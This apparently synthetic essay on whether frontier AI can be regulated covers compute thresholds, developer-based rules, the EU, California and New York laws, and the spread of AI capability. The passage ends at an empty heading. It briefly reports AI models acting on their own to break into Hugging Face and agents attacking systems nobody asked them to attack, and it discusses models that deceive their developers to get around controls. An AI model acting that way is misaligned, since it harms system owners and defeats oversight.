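# Can Frontier AI Be Regulated? The Argument from the Nature of the Technology and the Replies from Compute Governance and Licensing

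## The argument that AI cannot be restrained

Frontier AI regulation is the effort to govern how companies build and release the most capable artificial intelligence. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and it is general-purpose, meaning it can be used for a very wide range of tasks, including many its developer did not plan for. Companies have adopted rules for their own conduct, and since 2024 legislatures in Europe and the United States have added statutes. Some engineers, executives and scholars doubt that either can restrain AI, more because of the nature of the technology than the wording of any law. They argue that AI is software that serves almost any purpose and spreads quickly from whoever has it first. Others reply that the largest models still depend on scarce chips and a handful of developers, which gives regulators a point of control.

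### How companies make and run a frontier model

A language model, the kind of AI mostly at issue, consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using worked examples and graded attempts, until the model follows instructions and can carry out tasks such as writing software. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, compares the process to growing something rather than building it. Developers do not install abilities one at a time, which is partly why they cannot easily leave one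 out.

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations. Engineers call the total "training compute" and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). Frontier developers spread the work over many thousands of specialized chips in data centers. They keep buying more chips because models get predictably better at nearly every measured cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. Amodei and his co-founders helped to document these patterns, which are known as scaling laws.

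Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running one copy takes only a small part of the hardware used to train the model. Amodei expects that, at the data-center sizes he projects for about 2027, the computers that train a very powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and answer customers' requests over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and change.

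Few organisations work at the frontier. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest laboratories. Chinese developers are some way behind.

### What restraint could consist of

Self-regulation means rules that AI companies set for themselves or accept voluntarily, with no legal penalty for breaking them. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised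 the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Legislated controls are statutory duties and prohibitions backed by penalties. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act took effect in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposals, the two state laws require frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, along with system cards that assess their models' capabilities and dangers. These duties concern disclosure, and a developer that meets them does not need permission to train or release a model.

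Licensing would change that by forbidding an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until an authority permits it. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes something close to this. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and the government could block a release that presents unacceptable risks. He bases the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A strict license would go further, because a developer could not proceed if the authority had not responded.

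The remaining approach, compute governance, uses control over chips and data centers to monitor, steer or stop AI development. The best-known example is the US export controls that keep the most advanced chips out of China.

### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as possible, the case against restraint runs as follows.

1. One model serves every purpose, so a regulator cannot bar the harmful uses without losing useful ones.
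2. What one developer can do, others can soon do more cheaply, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. So a company that holds back only cedes its place to a rival.
4. A state that holds back its companies only moves development elsewhere, and states cannot verify agreements to hold back together.
5. A regime works only if it prevents the capability it aims at.

From these it follows that neither self-regulation nor legislated controls can work.

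If, as the argument claims, AI is general purpose, restraining its harmful uses also restrains beneficial ones. The same skill at finding software flaws helps an owner repair them and a thief break in. And if AI can be copied, capabilities will spread despite restraint. Researchers publish their methods, hardware gets cheaper, and a competitor can use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires part of the stronger model's ability. The spread of a capability from its first developer to many others is called diffusion, and the diffusion lag is the time between the capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a model that anyone can download.

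Proponents then use the premises about companies and states to reject successively broader proposals for restraint. They argue that if one company holds back, its rivals will not, and that if a country binds all its companies, other countries will not follow. They reject a treaty on the grounds that no one could check compliance.

How much a developer achieves by holding back depends on how far behind its rivals are. Suppose that a leading developer withholds a capability for *d* months, and that the nearest rival who is not holding back is *L* months behind. If the rival's progress does not depend on the leader's release, the capability reaches the world later by min(*d*, *L*), the smaller of the two numbers. A leader who waits a year with a rival four months behind delays the capability by four months. The word "only" in the premises about companies and states is therefore right if *L*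 is zero, because holding back then achieves nothing, but badly wrong if *L* is two years. Distillation complicates this calculation, because a rival who learns from the leader's outputs will fall further behind if the leader releases nothing.

If the first four premises are all true, they show only that restraint is burdensome, incomplete and temporary. The conclusion that restraint cannot work also requires the fifth premise, which proponents of the argument seldom state.

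### Who holds it, and in what form

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later moved to Microsoft AI, gave the problem its best-known name, containment. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an extract from his book *The Coming Wave*, defines containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms that constrain and control a technology at every possible level, which is closer to guardrails than to a sealed box. Given the incentives that drive technology forward, Suleyman writes, "containment is not, on the face of it, possible", and he adds at once that for everyone's sake it must be. That addition states a need without giving any reason to think it can be met.

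Suleyman is more useful when he lists questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain. He asks whether it has many uses or one, whether it is becoming less physical and more digital, and how fast its price and complexity are falling. (Fighter jets have not become cheap the way transistors have.) He also asks whether safe substitutes exist, as they did when governments banned CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Other questions concern how much damage a small actor can do with the technology, whether it can run without human oversight, whether it favours attack over defence, and how large an advantage it gives a state. AI looks hard to contain on almost all of these counts. But his last question is whether resource or engineering constraints hold the technology back, and he notes that silicon chips need specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge,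 which helps containment in the near term.

Suleyman considers regulation essential but insufficient. He argues that it does not stop determined bad actors or prevent accidents, and that it does not address strategic necessity, because every state wants both to restrain the technology and to own it. His example is China, which he says regulates civilian AI strictly while its military and industrial programme faces no meaningful barrier.

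The fullest recent version of the argument comes from Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science who is now at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating its development. Governments already regulate its use in hiring, lending and medicine. His doubts are about regulating the development of ever more capable models, where he finds three constraints.

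He calls the first the verification problem. Inspectors can look for a uranium plant, and even a biological weapons programme leaves some traces, such as orders to companies that synthesise DNA. Koonin says AI leaves none. Weights cross borders in seconds, the methods are in the open literature, and for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". He writes that nobody outside could tell whether rented computers were training a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) or running a weather forecast. This example is weaker than his claim, because a model of that size is well short of the frontier. Frontier training takes far more chips in far fewer places, and compute governance relies on that concentration.

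The next obstacle is self-interest. States sign agreements and then defect when compliance becomes a burden, as Koonin thinks they did with the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate accords. With AI, they would have military as well as economic reasons to defect. Democracies would also comply openly, but nobody could verify whether authoritarian states did, so a treaty might bind only the countries that caused the least concern.

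His third constraint, beneficial applications, restates the general-purpose premise as a political obstacle. Giving up AI development would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, and doctors, farmers and teachers would object. Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them for long. He acknowledges that AI has many domestic critics, but observes that they mostly attack its energy use and its deployment in policing, hiring and media, and seldom the country's place at the frontier.

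Koonin applies the same reasoning to a proposal that the government place supervisors inside AI companies, as it does with banks. He argues that bank supervision works because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI laboratory that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". This is a fair point about legal dependence, but he does not consider whether a laboratory's need for chips and electricity could serve the same purpose as a bank's need for a charter.

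Yet his conclusion is mild. He proposes shaping AI development instead of trying to prevent it. Laboratories in the United States would keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents and share them in confidence with a government body, which could require fixes before a problem became a crisis. The state would harden infrastructure against attack and pay for research into what goes on inside models. It would also seek narrow international agreements, for instance on AI that designs biological weapons, and keep the United States at the frontier. This last goal fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper. If capabilities spread as freely as the section on verification suggests, it would hardly matter who had them first. Koonin believes it matters enormously, so he has to assume that others would take long enough to catch up for the lead to be worth having.

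Amodei comes closest to asserting the whole argument. Near the end of his January essay, he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that such AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation. If one company declines to build it, he argues, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by decree, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he does not see how anyone could persuade them to stop without a means of enforcement. He adds that the money at stake, trillions of dollars a year, makes even simple measures hard to pass.

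In the next paragraph he allows an exception. Democracies could deny autocracies chips and chipmaking machines, gain a few years, and use that time to build more carefully. In the notation above, they would raise *L* to allow a larger *d*.

Amodei's confidence is open to question. Elsewhere in the same essay, he says that people who predict AI will inevitably seize power mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. His claim that nobody could induce rival states to slow down is also an argument from incentives, about a situation with no close precedent.

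Amodei has since given up most of his claim about slowing AI, though he maintains his claim about stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace". He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. His plan has outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei limits the slowdown to the lead that US companies hold over China, since anything longer would let Chinese projects pull ahead. This is the min(*d*, *L*) rule stated in words. In *We Must Pace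 the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

When the September essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, took the harder line that a slowdown lets adversaries without such scruples catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is. This is a good reply to the claim that the course of AI is fixed, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that some rival will reach a given capability. Many people in the industry think coordination is at least worth preparing for. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through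 international coordination.

### What it means for a regime to work

Suleyman, Koonin and Amodei accept most of the first four premises in some form, but none of them accepts the fifth, since each recommends measures even though they would not prevent powerful AI. Anyone judging whether regulation can work therefore has to state what would count as success, and there are at least four possible standards.

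- A regime *prevents* a capability if nobody acquires it while the regime lasts.
- It *delays* a capability if people acquire it later than they would have without the regime.
- It *shapes* a capability if developers build or release it differently because of the regime, for example with more testing, stronger safeguards or better protection of the weights.
- It *informs* if the public or the state learns things about models and their risks that it would otherwise have learned later or never.

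Regulation that fails to prevent an ability from spreading can still delay it, as an invented case shows. In January a company finishes a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Outside testers, whom the law requires, report the ability. The government warns software makers and blocks the release until May, by which time the company has added safeguards that block most requests for help with an attack. The following January a developer in another country publishes an open-weight model with the same ability and no safeguards, which anyone can download. The regime did not prevent the ability from becoming public, but it delayed public access by four months, and for the next eight months the only available version had safeguards. Software makers had a full year to look for and repair the flaws.

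The premises threaten the four standards to different degrees. Rapid copying rules out most prevention and shortens any delay, but a government can still learn what a domestic developer's tests have found. Relocation is a greater danger than copying to shaping and informing, because a laboratory that has left the country no longer files reports there. The demand that a regime prevent harm or count as a failure is stronger for some harms than for others. If one person with one copy could cause mass death, a delay that ends with everyone holding a copy may only postpone the disaster. But a delay of a few months may be most of what defenders need to stop break-ins through a flaw that can be repaired.

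## General purpose: what a law can regulate when one model has every use

How far the general-purpose premise holds depends on whether the law regulates what people do with a model, the model itself, or the company that develops it.

### General-purpose and dual-use

Officials often call AI a dual-use technology, a term from arms control for something with one civilian and one military use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, described frontier models this way. The EU's AI Act uses a better term, "general-purpose model", which it defines as a model that other companies can build into many different products and that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its provider markets it.

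*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's generality to its training. A task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, learns from past cases with known outcomes. A general-purpose model forms an internal representation of language during pre-training that also supports tasks nobody trained it for.

Enriched uranium is dual-use in the strict sense. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while bomb designers want about 90 percent, so an inspector can learn which purpose the material suits by measuring its enrichment. Electricity is general-purpose, and an inspector can't tell from the current in a cable whether it feeds a hospital or a forger's printing press. Governments instead regulate the companies that supply power, the safety of wiring and appliances, and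 the crimes people commit using electricity.

Encryption is harder to classify because it does one job, keeping data secret, for banks, dissidents and criminals alike. For much of the 1990s, the US government let companies freely export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits. The limit weakened protection for every foreign customer, honest or not, because a key's length determines its strength and is unrelated to its use. A law based on training compute has the same drawback, because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show what people will use it for.

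A model that finds software flaws is dual-use, because both owners and intruders can use that skill, and general-purpose, because the same weights can also translate contracts and write children's stories. A regulator who withdrew the model to stop break-ins would also stop the repairs and translations, and to that extent the premise is correct. But a law against breaking into computers does not restrict translators. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that many foreseeable misuses of AI, including identity fraud, are already crimes. However, such laws usually apply after the harm is done, and against people whom the police may never find.

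### Why legislators are early or late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody yet knows its effects. Once the effects are clear, companies and customers have built their work around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma is probably worse for a general-purpose model than for a drug or an aircraft, because the model's effects depend on uses that customers have not yet invented.

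A separate difficulty, the pacing problem, is that technology changes faster than legislatures act, even when legislators know what they want. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU enacted the law in 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

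Better information eases the dilemma, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think supplying it is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. They want officials and the public to understand the risks before dangerous properties appear, and to recognise those properties when they do. The pacing problem calls for rules that officials can revise without a new statute. The AI Act has some of these. It requires the Commission to update the criteria for the Act's strictest tier as the technology changes, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*.

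### Regulating what people do with a model

The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listed others as high-risk, including sorting job applicants and scoring borrowers. A company's duties depended on the "intended purpose" of its system, meaning the use the company specified. This suits a program that ranks résumés, but a general-purpose model has no intended purpose in that sense. Its developer could have avoided all the high-risk duties and left them to customers who had no way to examine how the model was trained. Member states had begun to amend the draft before ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT made the gap obvious. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

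Lawmakers have since postponed much of the original draft. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, an amending law called the AI Omnibus moved the rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models, which the draft lacked, is therefore enforceable more than a year before the draft's central list of high-risk uses.

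Rules on use can also cover far more than they need to. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, health care and similar services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have had to write an assessment for advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement, or for asking a language model to help draft the job description. When one tool has millions of harmless uses, a law that covers uses may burden more people than a law that covers a few developers.

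Some dangers also arise before a model has any users. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A rule for customers would have applied to nobody in that case. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the general point that if training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, its users can neither detect nor correct the tendency, and they may be the ones it deceives.

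Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend that regulators focus on uses and their effects. They observe that the same model raises concerns about suitability for children when it writes a bedtime story, confidentiality when it drafts a legal document, and security when it writes code, and that different bodies of law already deal with each. They are right about harms of this kind, since a court can judge a biased loan decision without knowing anything about training compute. Their advice is much less useful for harms like the one at Hugging Face.

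### Regulating the model: compute thresholds

A law that regulates models needs a property that distinguishes the models it should cover from the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that because the uses of a general-purpose model have no common purpose, regulators have little to work with except technical properties such as size and compute. These are easy to measure but only loosely related to particular harms, so the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

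Most legislators who regulate frontier models have chosen training compute. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more.

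Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By the same formula, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 and California at 10^26. The smaller model, which is the size Koonin chose for his example of undetectable training, falls below both. The larger one used nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of California's, and would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the latter.

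(The formula leaves out post-training. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, engineers count only the active ones.)

A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties. The Commission can also put a model in that category based on its capabilities. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has limited staff and needs a definite cutoff.

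The best-known American attempt to set a threshold was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and, after an amendment, only those that also cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued those who failed to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

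A compute threshold has one large practical advantage. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, so it knows before training starts whether the duties will apply, while nobody knows at that point what capabilities the model will have. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered a law that applied directly to models with dangerous properties. They objected that experts still disagree about how to recognise such properties, and that a developer whose duties began when it found one would have a reason not to look.

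Counting the compute is harder than the formula suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute spent generating artificial training data, on runs that fail and restart, or on a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to build a powerful model below the threshold. Should the law cover the second model too? States might answer such questions differently, so the same model could be covered in California but not in New York.

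New York's legislature has settled one such point in the RAISE Act. The final text, from the New York State Senate, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the total. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results on graded attempts, was taking a growing share of compute when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote. The definition does not mention artificial data or failed runs.

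### Gains that training compute misses

Even a perfect count of training compute would be useful only while training compute largely determined what a model could do. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it significantly outperformed every other frontier model, particularly in mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models in those fields and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Both models give better answers when they have more time to think. The computation a model performs while answering, called "inference compute", is not counted in the training total.

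*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls improvements of this kind "non-model gains" because they do not come from a better base model. One example is a version of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, with only 4 billion parameters. When researchers had it combine and refine many attempts at each problem, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. By the formula above, a model of that size would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold. One estimate that Caputo cites puts the world's stock of tokens at around 300 trillion, so in practice a compute threshold would not cover such a model.

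Extra compute can also narrow the gap between developers. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from China, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues see this as a problem for any regime that depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones, because an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may get similar results by running an open model for longer.

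Added tools and software have a similar effect. Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown, exploitable software flaw. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a cyber espionage campaign. Such additions cost little compared with training, and once somebody publishes the method, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues also consider what a model might do with assets its developer never had, such as a government's list of secret software flaws. A developer cannot test for this before release, but only a few organisations hold such assets.

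Distillation also weakens the measure, because the developer may count only the small model's parameters and tokens, no matter how much of its ability came from a larger model above the threshold. As training costs fall, more ordinary models cross any fixed threshold. Unless regulators revise it, the threshold will eventually cover many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones.

Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that supporters of SB 1047 mostly described 10^26 as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. On this view, a threshold is only a first filter that officials use to choose the few models they will examine for danger. Defenders can also point out that the base model still limits how much tools and thinking time can add. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near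 the frontier. But they reply that the weaker models anyone can obtain are improving too, so more people can do serious harm without using a model near the frontier.

Both sides seem right about different tasks. A threshold is good at finding the most capable models but poor at finding every model capable of a particular harm. How much the misses matter depends on whether a regulator can add those models later. In the EU, the Commission can add a model that falls below 10^25. The RAISE Act has no such provision, so a model below 10^26 stays outside it however capable it proves. False alarms would matter a great deal if a developer had to stop and wait for permission, but they matter less while the only duty is to publish a document.

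### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating the company. Their illustrative statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier. They leave open what duties the statute should impose, mentioning options from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

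Ball and Ramakrishnan model their proposal to regulate frontier developers on American banking and insurance law, which they contrast with the law on medicines. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so the regulator supervises the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is much more like a bank. It might fail to keep a powerful new training method secret, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. A law that regulates each model separately would not cover any of these risks.

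The approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model, which is hard because developers constantly adjust their models. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capability it had found in anything it was training, storing or running, and file an extra report before a major decision.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries so that none passed $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long experience of that trick, and it would be hard to hide with so few companies at the frontier. A large technology company could also easily dispute which of its projects count, because the spending test covers research aimed at models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

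The harder objection is that rules for the largest companies would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. They recommend heavy spending on protecting infrastructure, because restrictions on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between states. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for companies do little about open-weight models. They add that strict entry requirements may protect established companies from competition, and that compliance can turn into box-ticking.

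These limits are serious if the aim is to prevent a capability from spreading, but they matter much less if the aim is to inform regulators. Frontier companies will usually be the first to see a new capability, and a regulator who watches them will hear of it before it reaches anyone else.

### Three laws at the end of 2026

Existing laws mix these approaches. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act each use a compute threshold to identify frontier models and place the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's original version also used compute to define a large developer. The legislature switched to revenue in its 2026 amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory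 that has not begun to sell anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would catch such a laboratory.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Main duties at the frontier | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | As in California, plus registration every two years |
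| Time allowed for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Status | Duties apply from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

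For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. New York's legislature originally set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, then amended them to $1 million and $3 million. The final act also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

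New York's remaining requirements are mostly that large developers document their safety practices and follow them. A large developer's safety framework must cover how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights, and manages the use of its models inside the company. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework, so the company's commitments have some legal force. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer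 must file a disclosure statement, but it does not need the state's approval.

European officials have more power. The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to make changes and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Staff numbers may limit the office more than its legal powers do. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that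 evaluates models.

The American states are at an earlier stage. Newsom ordered California officials in September to speed up a system of independent safety audits, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). New York's new AI office made its first full-time hire that month, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration for large developers, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the act. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains, and Congress is weighing proposals to override such laws.

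The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of whether these laws would inform anyone. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a corporate blog post" (reported in Chinese by 高). The Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. New York's 72-hour rule defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, a break-in that injured nobody and did less than catastrophic damage would count only if the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the same thing happened in New York in 2027, the state might also learn of it from a company's website.

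## How AI capability spreads, and how fast

According to the premise about copying, others can soon do what one developer can do. How a capability spreads determines whether "soon" means weeks or years, and whether "others" means a few large companies or anyone with a laptop. It can spread through published methods, open-weight releases, falling training costs, and the distillation or theft of another developer's model.

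### Four channels

Much of the skill in training a model is know-how that researchers have published. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from the training data, and choosing the right model size for the available compute. Developers can slow the spread of know-how by keeping new methods secret, but they can't stop it, and they can't withdraw methods that others have read. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained its reasoning model o1 when it released a preview in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper describing how to train one.

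An open-weight release gives recipients the finished model, so they need no skill in training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that publishing the weights ends these options permanently. No other channel is so hard to reverse, because a single upload makes the model available to everyone. The developer can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. AISI also lists benefits of open models: users can run them privately, adapt them, study them, and rely on them staying unchanged.

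The cost of training a model to a given capability falls because chips perform more calculations per dollar each year and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. Capability can spread this way even if the leader publishes nothing and guards its weights perfectly, since a newcomer can train its own model from scratch. Nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm, though a government can raise the cost for particular buyers through chip export controls.

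Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves a developer much of the trial and error that went into training the stronger model to answer well. The stronger model's owner can close the developer's accounts but can't take back answers the developer has already collected.

AI capability can spread when a model's weights are stolen or leaked. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, and the copies stayed in circulation. An intelligence service that stole weights would presumably keep them to itself, so the capability would reach only one more actor.

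### The distillation disputes of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still training on the outputs of American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

The disputes concern how far the followers depend on the leaders. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by distillation, American companies could lengthen the lag by policing their accounts. The numbers alone don't show how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 percent of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier training example, but it would be a large collection for post-training, where developers use far less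 data and quality matters more.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) thinks people overrate distillation. He points instead to reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks such as repairing a program, which a model practises while software grades the results. He says the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the companies close behind them, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If he is right, closing accounts would delay the followers somewhat, but they could still buy last year's environments. Lambert puts no figure on either factor, and the accusers' figures, which measure how hard the followers tried, are a poor guide to how much they gained.

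### How fast the cost falls

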